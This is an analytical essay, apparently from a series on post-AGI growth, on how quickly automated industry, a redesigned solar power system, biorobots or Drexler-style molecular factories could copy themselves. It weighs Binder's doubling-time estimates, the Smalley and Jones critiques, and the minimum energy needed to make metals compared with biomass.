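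The claim that machines need materials other than living tissue rests partly on physics and partly on present practice. A long power line has to conduct electricity, and no living tissue conducts nearly as well as copper. A furnace has to stay solid at temperatures that would burn any tissue. But physics doesn't require a robot's limbs or a factory's walls to be steel, and engineers decide how many parts of an economy depend on materials made in furnaces.

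Thermodynamics sets the least energy needed to turn a natural raw material into a finished one. Actual processes use more, by an amount that depends on the equipment. Physics also limits how fast a casting can lose heat, but it does not determine how many machines a steelworks contains or how long the cooled casting waits for a lorry.

The link between cost and growth is arithmetic and holds for any technology, so present practice is enough to explain why machines copy themselves slowly today. Someone who believes they always will has to show that physical limits alone would make copying take longer than the few days a fly needs.

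## The case that redesigned machines could double in weeks

Companies usually want machines that last for decades and need few workers. This makes sense when borrowing is cheap and wages are high, but it leads to heavy, elaborate machines that take a lot of material and energy to copy. Perhaps industry doubles slowly because nobody has designed it to double quickly. An economy with very cheap robot labour and a strong reason to expand could choose lighter equipment that wears out sooner, and still make it from metal, plastic and silicon.

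Binder tested this idea in 2026 in two sequels to the one-year estimate. In one, Binder considered only production methods that industry uses now or has used in the past, and estimated a doubling time of four to eight months. The other presents a design for a solar power system that could double in about two weeks. The two-week figure is an upper limit on how fast a solar-powered economy could grow, but it doesn't show that the rest of industry could keep up.

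### Faster copying with known methods

Binder starts from an automated economy that uses 2017 methods, runs its plants around the clock, doesn't wait for permits and builds as fast as today's fastest builders. It grows at λ = 0.68 a year, so it doubles in about 12 months. Binder's earlier calculation of a 1.2-year doubling time also allowed for more expensive mining and energy, which the new figures leave out.

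Much of today's capital exists only because people work with it. Offices are the largest part, and the rest includes drivers' cabs, locker rooms, car parks and payroll departments. Without them λ rises to 0.88 and the doubling time falls to nine and a half months. Binder is more confident of this gain than of any other, which seems justified, since a mine without miners doesn't need to provide for them. But some of the amounts are guesses. Binder takes a tenth off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings to allow for cabs and bathrooms, and assumes that an automated firm would still need some of the work that accountants and managers do.

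Better management adds less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range makes roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, the part economists trace to management, research, computing and workers' education. Half of that improvement would come from saving labour, which would hardly matter once labour was cheap.

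Equipment that wears out sooner could matter more. A machine's yearly cost is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value. Suppose a durable machine costs $100,000 and loses 4% of its value each year, while a flimsy one that does the same work costs $50,000 and loses 20%. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $9,000 a year and the flimsy one $12,500, so a company would buy the durable one. In an economy that grows at 70% a year, the interest rate would be about 70%, because money spent on a machine could have grown that fast elsewhere. The durable machine would then cost $74,000 a year and the flimsy one $45,000, so the company would buy the flimsy one.

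An economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would provide almost all its service after it had become a negligible part of the stock of machines, so paying for those later years would gain little.

How much cheaper the equipment could become is uncertain. A foundation has to support its load and a cable has to carry its current, even if the owner plans to replace them next year. Binder asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate a limit for each type of equipment. With those limits, λ rises from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, and about half of the increase comes from buildings and other structures. Binder calls the individual limits ballpark figures, and no measurements support them.

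Binder expects robots and computing to do a person's work for about 8% of the present wage, which would also lead many industries to use more labour and less of everything else. In the central case, half of all industries cut their ordinary machinery per unit of output by more than 50%. Economists have measured how readily companies substitute labour for machinery, but only from small changes in wages, and nobody has seen what companies do when the cost of labour falls by 92%.

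American history gives some independent support for this case. Between 1947 and 2017, the fastest rate at which the US economy could have copied itself with free labour fell by more than half, because companies kept replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill with 50 workers can use less equipment per tonne of steel than one with five, so it is the better choice if robots do the work.

Binder therefore had a computer pick the best recipe for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare across the years. A recipe also comes with its suppliers, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 has to use the construction methods and law firms of 1972. All the robots and computers come from 2017. The resulting economy takes much of its heavy industry from the earliest tables and most of its machinery from 1987.

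| Changes to the automated economy | Growth rate λ (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, quick construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices, cabs and other things for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
| Older recipes where they help, without things for human workers; only the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
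| Older recipes for all 97 sectors, with better management and shorter-lived equipment as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The gains in the last row depend partly on comparing inflation-adjusted dollar values of machinery from different decades, which is less reliable than comparing tonnes of steel. Still, all the recipes ran at full scale in real factories, and they make it plausible that the one-year doubling time reflects human wages and low interest rates more than any physical limit of working with metal. Binder doubts that known methods can do much better than four months, so doubling in weeks would need new designs.

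### Why solar power becomes the slowest part

Binder calculated a payback time for each industry, measured in the industry's own product, to see where new designs would help most. For steel, that means counting the steel in steelworks and in the trucks and cranes that help build them. The industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

With 2017 technology, the payback time is 18 days for iron and steel, 29 for machine tools and 30 for electricity, which comes mostly from fuel. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at about 41 days. When solar farms replace fuel, the payback time for electricity rises to almost 1.6 years. The economy's maximum growth rate then falls from λ = 1.15 a year to 0.48, which lengthens the doubling time from seven months to 17.

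A fast-growing economy could not simply keep burning fossil fuels. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building an economy five times as large as today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion are recoverable. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The same source puts the doubling time at 1.9 years with solar panels and four-hour batteries at 2023 costs. Binder gives a similar figure, closer to two years than one, for an electrified economy in general.

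If their performance were near the limits set by physics, fuel, nuclear power and solar power could all generate the energy used to build their equipment within days or weeks. Binder chose to redesign solar power because nuclear plants are large and take a long time to build, while a solar farm can expand in small pieces.

### A power system that lasts one year

A complete solar power system needs panels, equipment to carry the electricity to users, and batteries for the night. Binder gave each part the least material that would let it work for one year. Solar farms today usually have to last about 25 years, and most of a panel's weight protects it for that long.

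The redesigned panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil. It is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper. Machines would unroll it over the ground and fix it in place with steel staples. The film generates electricity in two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to catch about 99% of the light it can use.

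A square metre of this film takes 4.1 megajoules to make. The perovskite accounts for only 7% of that, the plastic sheets for almost half and the coatings that keep out moisture for nearly a third. At a sunny site, a square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of it and that dust, heat and wiring then waste a fifth:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts, or about 3.5 megajoules a day

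The film alone therefore pays back its energy in 1.2 days.

It takes more energy to build the equipment that moves this electricity. Copper cables collect the current from about a hectare of film and bring it to a converter, which raises the voltage so that the long-distance line can be thinner. Binder gave the converter ordinary silicon switches. Silicon carbide would work better, but its crystals grow too slowly for an industry that has to double in weeks. With silicon, the converter's iron core has to be 2.7 times as heavy. Bare aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power to the factories.

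The batteries use iron because iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain. Charging turns the ore into metal, and the battery releases energy as the metal rusts in air. It returns only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but a lithium-ion battery needs roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. In a fast-growing system, saving that material matters more than the lost electricity.

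Payback depends mostly on how far the power has to travel:

| Distance to users | Payback without batteries | Payback with batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Batteries save energy on long routes because a line that carries steady power day and night needs much less metal than one that carries it all at noon. At 1,000 km, the cables, converters and lines account for 6.6 days of the 10.4-day payback time, the batteries for 2.0 and the panels for 1.8. The panels' share is larger than 1.2 days because the system needs extra film to make up for losses in the lines and batteries. These figures assume that producing each material takes as much energy as it does now. If it took only the least energy that physical law allows, the thermodynamic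 floor, payback would take about three days.

The panels' short life would slow growth very little. If the system doubled every 16 days, it would double almost 23 times before a panel failed, and only one new panel in several million would be a replacement. Even if the film lasted just three months, replacements would make up about 2% of production. Once growth stopped, the owners would have to rebuild the whole system every year, but by Binder's figures that would take only about 3% of its output.

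### Why today's payback times are not a hard limit

The reader who told Forethought that solar payback sets a hard limit had a reasonable case. The figure of one to four years came from a review of many studies, and another study found a payback of about half a year for a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil. Neither figure includes the batteries a factory would need. Aluminium smelters and chip plants cannot stop for long, so they would have to store power for cloudy or windless weather. After adding storage and the factories, the reader expected a solar- or wind-powered factory to take years to copy itself.

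In the discussion that followed, the reader agreed that solar panels could take much less time to generate the energy used to make them, but pointed out that physics limits their efficiency. Most of the improvement would have to come from making panels with less energy, which could continue only until they became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

Binder's design takes this route. Its efficiency of 25% is slightly below the laboratory record of 28% for two-layer perovskite cells, so the short payback comes from using far less material rather than converting more light. The calculation includes batteries, 1,000 km of power line and 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down in the wind. An outdoor test would be needed to show whether the staples are enough. A steady loss of film would slow growth very little, but one storm that tore up an entire field would stop the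 factories that depended on it.

The objection is right about the early years, because the first automated factories would have to run on power stations much like today's. Later machines might still double in weeks if engineers can make working panels as light as Binder's.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy that goes directly into the panels, lines and batteries, but not the energy needed to build the smelters, workshops and trucks used to make them. This omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. It matters more in an economy that doubles every two weeks, because most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced little so far.

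For example, building one pot for smelting aluminium takes 2.6 terajoules (2.6 million megajoules) of energy. The pot produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules. After 2.6 / 62 of a year, or about 15.5 days, it has produced aluminium with as much embodied energy as the pot itself. Binder calls this the breakeven time.

When a stock grows exponentially at rate λ, the average age of its members is 1/λ. At λ = 0.05 a day, the average pot is 20 days old, so its cost falls on only 20 days' worth of aluminium. This adds 15.5 / 20, or 78%, to the energy needed for each tonne. More generally, each step in building the power system takes this much energy:

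energy for the step = direct energy × (1 + λ × breakeven time)

Binder estimated both quantities for 36 processes. Measured in days of the system's own output, the direct energy adds up to 10.4 days. To find what the factories add, Binder multiplied each process's direct energy by its breakeven time and added up the results. Aluminium smelting contributes 2.97 days × 15.5 days, or about 46. Making the transmission towers contributes 29 and making the silicon switches 17. The total is 154, in units of days squared, so

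payback time = 10.4 + 154λ

Faster growth lengthens the payback time, because it leaves the factories younger. The highest possible growth rate is still one divided by the payback time, which means that λ multiplied by the payback time equals 1:

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The 1 on the right stands for all the electricity that the system produces. The first term is the share that goes into building factories, and the second is the share that goes directly into panels, lines and batteries. The usual formula for a quadratic equation gives

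λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 16.5 / 308 = 0.0536 a day

and a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0536, or 12.9 days. At that rate, factories take 44% of the electricity and new generating equipment takes 56%. If the factories were free, the system would double in 7.2 days.

Supply delays, the time between using energy to make something and having it in operation, lengthen the doubling time to about 16 days. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build, but an aluminium smelter could take up to five because its lining cracks if it heats up too quickly.

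| Design | Doubling time with factories | With supply delays as well |
|---|---|---|
| Users beside the panels, no batteries | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Users beside the panels, with batteries | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, no batteries | 19 days | 23 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, with batteries | 13 days | 16 days |

The factory estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. Claude sized the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and estimated how long each would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important plants with the American industries that do similar work. The breakeven time is 38 days for today's aluminium industry, compared with 16 for the design, and 235 days for today's chip-making, compared with 151. For most plants, the existing industry needs between one and six times as much capital as the design. Trucking needs 19 times as much,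 because trucks now spend much of their time parked. Two of Claude's plants are heavier than their real counterparts.

When Binder replaced all of Claude's plants with the amount of capital that industries use today, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before any delays. The increase is limited because, although more expensive factories slow growth, slower growth gives each factory more time to pay for itself. If the figure of 154 were too low by a factor of two, the doubling time would be about 16 days, and by a factor of ten, 31 days. An AI model's mistakes about individual plants would therefore have to be very large, and mostly in the same direction, to change the answer from weeks to many months.

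Growth at this speed could not last long. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth with film would supply about 6,000. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take a little more than eight doublings, or four and a half months at 16 days each. Some of the scarcer elements in the design would run short well before then.

### What the estimate leaves open

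Parts of the system are unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make two-layer perovskite cells on a large scale. The batteries depend on a catalyst that would need to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. The catalyst problem is minor, because with a simpler catalyst the batteries would still return about 50% of the energy put into them, down from about 55%. The cells matter more, because the design has no other way to make electricity from so little material.

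It is also unclear how soon anyone could build such a system. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, which advanced AI might compress, but doesn't estimate how long the work would take. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo shared the interview on an online forum and commented that Binder's analyses show that explosive industrial growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder calculates the highest speed that a design allows, and a society might reach that speed late or decide against it. As far as energy is concerned, though, the calculation is good evidence of what machines could ever do.

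Energy is only one of the things that would have to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and more complicated factories. When readers asked about chips after the first part of the series, Binder argued on LessWrong that chip-making needs only a small share of an automated economy's capital, and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow production. Binder added that this was not based on a detailed investigation. The answer also concerned an economy that doubles about once a year. Making an advanced chip now takes about three months, which is a modest delay at that pace, but a power system that copies itself every 16 days would double several times while the chip was being made.

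According to Binder's industry tables, λ would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year if energy were free and everything else, apart from the offices and cabs, stayed as it was in 2017. The economy would still need five and a half months to double, because machine tools, steel and other heavy equipment would then hold it back. The industries that make them would have to copy themselves about ten times faster before the whole economy could double as quickly as its power supply.

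## The case for using living cells or molecular machines instead

Steelworks and machine tools copy themselves too slowly to keep up with a power system that doubles every two weeks. Engineers might instead reprogram living cells to grow robots and equipment, or build machines as small as the parts of a cell but made of stronger materials. Either way, the tiny units would multiply first and build large objects only at the end.

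### A billion tonnes of flies

In a 2025 online discussion, a commenter described a way to make robots from living cells. AI systems would design the DNA of a fly-sized creature, and specialised laboratory equipment would produce the first thousand. These would multiply on cheap feed, doubling in number every two days. They would then combine into large "biorobots" that reused their cells, through a process similar to a caterpillar's metamorphosis into a butterfly.

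A thousand flies of one milligram each weigh one gram. Ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each weigh 10¹² kilograms, or a billion tonnes, about as much as all the world's people and cattle. The mass therefore has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵:

log₂(10¹⁵) = 49.8 doublings, which take about 100 days at two days each

The commenter allowed a few more days or weeks for the metamorphosis. The starting number matters little, since beginning with a single fly would add only 20 days. At the 3.7-day doubling time of the Riyadh house flies, the growth would take six months.

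Joining the flies together is the least plausible step. Metamorphosis normally rebuilds a single animal. The nearest natural example of many organisms joining into one body is probably the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. When its single-celled amoebae run out of food, up to 100,000 of them gather and crawl away as one slug a few millimetres long. But a 100-kilogram robot would take 100 million flies, and each fly's gut, shell and muscles would have to be dismantled first.

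The Forethought author also doubted that the scheme could avoid the tendency of larger organisms to reproduce more slowly. Large animals already grow by multiplying small units. A calf starts as one cell, and mammalian cells can divide about once a day, so the 45 or so doublings needed for a large body could in principle take about six weeks. But a calf spends nine months in the womb and at least another year growing. Arranging cells into working organs evidently takes much longer than producing the cells.

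Control is another problem. Human workers change what they do as the economy's needs change. The Forethought author doubted that DNA could specify all that behaviour or that the creatures could learn to follow an AI's instructions. A designer could give each finished robot a chip and a radio, but ordinary factories would have to make them.

Another participant warned that other organisms would try to eat and infect the creatures and keep adapting to them. The commenter replied that cattle cope with this and the design would start from existing animals. The same participant thought there would be enough feed, because rice fields leave about a billion tonnes of dry straw a year, which would cost around $165 billion. Supplying the feed in time would be harder, because half of the flies' final mass would appear in the last two days. If flies are 70% water, those two days would take 150 million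 tonnes of dry matter, as much as eight weeks' production of rice straw, even if the flies wasted none of it. Straw is also mostly fibre, with little of the protein that flies need.

The participants argued most about how long the design work would take. Some faults in a living thing show up only after weeks or months, so engineers would have to wait that long to learn whether a fix had worked. The commenter expected AI to do research about 100 times faster than people, which would fit one or two centuries of theory and programming into a year or two. Simulations would then catch most of the faults, and the few real experiments would mainly correct the simulations. The critic compared this to training a weather model only on British data and expecting it to forecast American weather. The commenter answered that the simulations would also draw on basic physics and chemistry. A third participant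 thought that 100 to 200 years of such work, by a growing population free to ignore regulations, would very probably make biorobots cheaper and quicker to build than ordinary robots.

The critic's point about waiting seems the stronger one for the next few years. If each trial took three months, two years would allow only eight rounds of correction, so the first design would have to be nearly right.

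Even if biorobots worked, they could keep doubling every two days only while raw materials, power plants and factories kept up, as the commenter accepted. Binder's estimate of 1.1 years already assumes the free labour that biorobots would supply. Biorobots would help most at the start, while there are few robots. If today's stock of fewer than 100,000 humanoids doubled once a year, it would take at least 17 years to reach ten billion.

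### Algae, ribosomes and stronger materials

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the If Anyone Builds It web page accompanies, argue that tiny machines could replace the factories as well. Besides algae, they cite the ribosome, the part of every cell that makes proteins. A ribosome reads a strand of genetic instructions and links amino acids in the order given. Different instructions produce different proteins, and ribosomes are nearly the same in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines.

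Proteins can also build materials other than protein. Ribosomes make proteins that guide calcium and phosphorus into the hard crystal in bone, and plants use enzymes to make lignin, the tough substance in wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a sufficiently clever designer could use ribosomes to make tools that put individual atoms in place, and that those tools could then build machines smaller and stronger than any protein.

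Advocates of atom-placing arms have an explanation for why evolution never produced one. Proteins keep their folded shape mainly through attractions at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. This weakness helps natural selection, because a random mutation often changes a protein slightly without ruining it, and occasionally improves it. A tightly bonded structure allows fewer such changes. An atom-placing arm would also be useless until it was complete, so natural selection could not reach it through small improvements, but an engineer can design the whole arm before building any of it.

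This may explain why nature has no such tools, but it doesn't show that they would work. Ribosomes show only that one machine can make an enormous range of proteins. Bone is the best evidence that proteins can direct the building of harder materials, but it forms in water, where living cells constantly maintain it, and making bone is very different from making copper cable.

Ajeya Cotra makes a more cautious case in her discussion with Lee, where she suggests that AI might skip ordinary robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that ends in small, partly biological replicators. She doesn't give this route its own probability, but she thinks a very low one would be hard to justify.

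### Drexler's molecular factories

In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that chemists learn to design proteins and then use them to build machinery that could position reactive molecules with atomic accuracy. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses the physics of such machinery, including friction, heat and placement errors, and describes a way to build it, starting with large molecules in solution.

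In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, so chemists rely on some parts of a molecule reacting more readily than others. In Drexler's design, a conveyor carries a molecule to a tool, which presses it against a chosen spot. This prevents most unwanted reactions because the molecules involved never meet. To add carbon to a surface, for instance, the tool would push a reactive carbon atom into a strained bond there. A quarter turn would break one of the two bonds holding the atom to the tool, and a pull would break the other.

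Molecular machines would be fast because they are small. An arm 10 centimetres long that moves at one metre a second crosses its own length ten times a second. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, does so ten million times a second. If each arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, a kilogram of the tiny arms processes a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of the large ones.

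*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a minimal self-copying molecular machine that Drexler proposed in 1992, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. If one arm placed a million atoms a second, close to the rate Drexler expects for single reactions, it would finish a copy in 20 seconds. At a thousand atoms a second, it would take about five and a half hours.

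Drexler also designed a factory to make large objects. Freitas and Merkle report that it would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a product weighing about a kilogram in roughly an hour. The smallest devices would join molecules into blocks, and larger devices would join the blocks into bigger ones. If the factory weighed about as much as its product, it could copy itself every hour. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same doubling time for microscopic replicators based on Drexler's work.

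### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of these machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article, he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, since they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to release what they held.

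*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Drexler replied that he had never proposed holding each atom separately. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, he argued, so a tool needs to position only the molecule, and enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers.

When Drexler compared his proposed machines to enzymes, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that life cannot make crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that a machine that depended on enzymes therefore could not build a radio or a laser, and that one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

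Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, sometimes from vapour, and he argued that precise positioning would let them combine these materials in complex arrangements. Smalley still thought that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would form "a very, very short list". He believed any other reaction would need a tool much like an enzyme, surrounded by liquid.

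Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's, because ribosomes position molecules without fingers. Smalley also overstated the need for water. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov reported that an enzyme from pig pancreas worked in almost dry organic solvent at 100 °C, although a living animal had made the enzyme.

The length of Smalley's list matters much more, because a machine that copies itself needs a reliable reaction for every material in its body. Drexler gave reasons to expect many such reactions but did not show that a complete set exists. Experiments have demonstrated a few. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. This is the kind of reaction Drexler had in mind, but it involved only one element.

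### Jones's objections

Richard Jones accepts that machines can work at this scale, since cells are full of them, but in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines, he asks whether rigid ones can. Drexler's gears and bearings look stable in computer models, but real surfaces often rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond clusters end up with a coating like graphite. Commenting on another post, the physicist Philip Moriarty, another critic, granted that diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few materials that avoid this problem.

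Drexler calculated that heat would make the tip of a molecular arm stray by less than the width of an atom. Jones agrees with the method but doubts that this is enough, because the supports and all the other parts would shake too. A commenter under the LessWrong post *the hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that microscopes have held their tips steady to within an atom at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't prevent atomic precision, but a microscope tip sits on a large, solid instrument, so it doesn't show that a gearbox could be as precise.

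Friction could limit how fast machines copy themselves. In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Drexler says that good molecular bearings would have far less friction than ordinary ones. Jones replies on his blog that the book's friction estimates are much too low wherever simulations allow a comparison. A factory full of tiny parts would also have an enormous sliding surface area, so even slight friction could overheat it. Running the machines more slowly would reduce the heat. Even a thousand times slower, the one-hour factory would copy itself in six weeks, about the time a rat population takes to double.

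Other problems could stop the factory altogether. Its interior has to stay free of water and oxygen, yet raw materials must come in and products must go out. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but these are flexible and let some of the wrong ones through. Drexler sketched a rigid device for the job, and an electric motor, but didn't work out either in detail. The motor would need extremely precise gaps between parts that are constantly shaking.

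Jones and Drexler agree that research should begin with soft, wet machines like those in cells. They disagree about whether such machines could build hard, dry ones, which need completely different surroundings. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, Jones had no idea how anyone would make that transition but could not rule it out on technical grounds. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, another post on his blog, he says Drexler's book *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors, but he expects the technology to be much harder to build than its supporters think.

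The deeper disagreement is about what evolution has already achieved. Jones wrote in Physics World that billions of years of evolution have made life highly optimised for the physics of very small things, so engineers will struggle to do better. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution never reached the best designs. Jones is more convincing about machines that work in water, where evolution has had the most opportunity to improve designs. Evolution has never tested rigid machines in a vacuum, so its record is little evidence either way about how well they would work.

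### What laboratories have built

Biologists have made more progress with cells than engineers have with rigid molecular machines. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They did not know what 149 of the genes did. The bacterium doubled in about three hours, compared with one hour for the 901-gene version they had started from. It needed a rich broth, and the researchers had to put its genome into an existing cell to get it growing.

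Other groups work without cells, mixing purified proteins, ribosomes and DNA in a tube. In 2020 Kai Libicher and colleagues reported a mixture that copied its own DNA, more than 116,000 letters long, and made at least 30 of the proteins that help ribosomes work. It made about half of these proteins in amounts at least as large as the researchers had put in. To double, a mixture would have to do this for every component, including the ribosomes, which in this case came from bacteria. In the same year Barbora Lavickova and colleagues supplied a similar mixture with fresh ingredients and DNA, and it kept replacing some of its own proteins for more than a day.

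Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has advanced much further. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues used an AI system called RFdiffusion to design proteins that stick to chosen targets. In laboratory tests 19% of the designs worked, about 100 times the success rate of earlier methods. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46% with another system, BindCraft. Self-assembly depends on selective sticking, so these results make new soft machines more likely. Drexler's next step is harder, because the proteins would have to hold reactive molecules in position and build something from them.

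### Energy still has to be stored and moved

Binder points out that even if the machines worked, they would still have to store energy for the night and move it to wherever people or factories used it. A battery built atom by atom can't hold more energy than its chemical bonds allow, and a perfect cable still has electrical resistance. An economy of such machines that sent power across a country would therefore take weeks to double, much like Binder's solar design.

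The limit is looser if the machines do all their work where the sunlight falls. If building Binder's system took only the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the system would collect as much energy as was used to build it in 0.4 days without batteries or long power lines, compared with about three days with both. Binder concludes that energy requirements alone cannot rule out doubling in several days.

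Drexler's one-hour factory seems to beat this easily, but it relies on some other process to make its raw material, a solution of organic molecules. Recovering a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules. To double every hour, a one-kilogram machine made of carbon would have to collect that much energy in 1.44 hours. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's film delivers, the machine would need about 160 square metres of collector, so it could weigh only 6 grams per square metre, compared with 100 for Binder's film.

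A machine that thin could resemble a layer of algae. But an economy also needs ore from one place and factories in another, and the cables, batteries and vehicles that connect them add mass that collects no sunlight.

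## Do machines need scarcer elements and more energy than living things?

Sceptics attribute part of the difference in copying speed to the elements that machines and organisms need. Organisms get most of theirs from air and water, while machines also need metals from rock. This could slow copying if a kilogram of metal takes more energy to make than a kilogram of tissue, or if the right elements are hard to find and dig up.

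### The least energy for a kilogram

Iron ore is mostly iron bonded to oxygen. The thermodynamic floor for making iron, meaning the least energy physically possible, is therefore the energy needed to remove the oxygen. Embodied energy is the energy producers actually use, including lost heat and the energy for mining and grinding. By convention, electricity is counted as the energy in the fuel a power station would burn to generate it, which makes some materials look further from their floors than they are.

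Binder gives a floor of 6.6 megajoules per kilogram for iron and 29 for aluminium. The floor for sugar follows from the overall reaction in photosynthesis:

6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

Making 180 grams of glucose this way takes at least 2,880 kilojoules, or 16 megajoules per kilogram. Taking the carbon dioxide from ordinary air instead of a tank of pure gas adds about half a megajoule per kilogram. Cells also contain protein and fat, which hold more energy than sugar, so making dry biomass takes at least about 20 megajoules per kilogram.

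The minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of iron is less than half that for a kilogram of sugar, mainly because iron atoms are heavy. Pulling the oxygen off an iron atom in ore takes about as much energy as pulling it off a carbon atom in carbon dioxide. But an iron atom weighs more than four times as much, so a kilogram of iron has far fewer atoms to free. Aluminium's minimum energy is high because its atoms are fairly light and hold oxygen about twice as tightly.

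| Material | Made from | Floor (MJ per kg) | Energy used now (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Sulphide ore | Below zero | 37 |
| Iron (steel for current use) | Iron ore | 6.6 | 13 |
| Sugar | Carbon dioxide and water | 16 | At least 47, as absorbed light |
| Polypropylene and polyethylene | Fossil carbon and water | 16 to 17.5 | 28 |
| Dry cells | Carbon dioxide, water and minerals | About 20 | – |
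| Aluminium | Aluminium ore | 29 | 76 |

The plastics seem to take as little energy to make as sugar only because their carbon comes from coal, oil or gas and has already lost its oxygen. A factory that started from carbon dioxide, as a plant does, would need at least about 46 megajoules to make a kilogram of polyethylene.

Organisms have no energy advantage in practice either. Steelmakers use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and the best steelworks have hardly improved on that ratio in decades. A plant has to absorb at least eight photons for each molecule of carbon dioxide it turns into sugar. Even if all the photons are red, that comes to 47 megajoules per kilogram of sugar, three times the theoretical minimum, not counting the sugar the plant uses to stay alive.

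Leaves also waste most of the sunlight that falls on them. A square metre of Binder's solar film would deliver about 3.5 megajoules a day. That would be enough to make 270 grams of steel or 45 grams of aluminium, if smelters could run entirely on electricity without using more energy than they do now. The fastest-growing crops add about 50 grams of dry matter per square metre on a very good day. So if energy were the only limit, a steel machine could grow faster than a maize plant with the same dry weight and collecting area.

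### Counting the water

These comparisons leave out water, which makes up most of a living thing and takes almost no energy to absorb. If a cell is 70% water, a kilogram of living cells contains 300 grams of dry matter and takes a minimum of about 6 megajoules to make, slightly less than a kilogram of iron. Duckweed is more than 90% water, so its minimum is only one or two megajoules per kilogram, which is part of the reason it doubles so easily.

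Whether to compare wet or dry kilograms depends on what the material has to do. A cell needs water because molecules drift through it to the enzymes that use them. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), an essay on self-copying space probes, argues that life's watery surroundings concentrate and transport materials without extra equipment. A factory needs pipes, pumps and conveyors instead. Wet kilograms are therefore the fairer measure for comparing a whole cell with a whole factory.

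Water provides much less structural support than wood or iron. Dry wood is roughly as stiff as steel for its weight, measured along the grain, but the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of it is more than twice that for iron. A replicator that needs a rigid frame would therefore need more energy to make it from wood than from iron.

Differences in energy use leave much of the gap in doubling speed unexplained, even in the comparison that most favours life. Wet duckweed takes, at minimum, perhaps a tenth of the energy per kilogram that industry now uses to make steel. But the fastest duckweed doubles more than 300 times faster than Binder's automated industry would.

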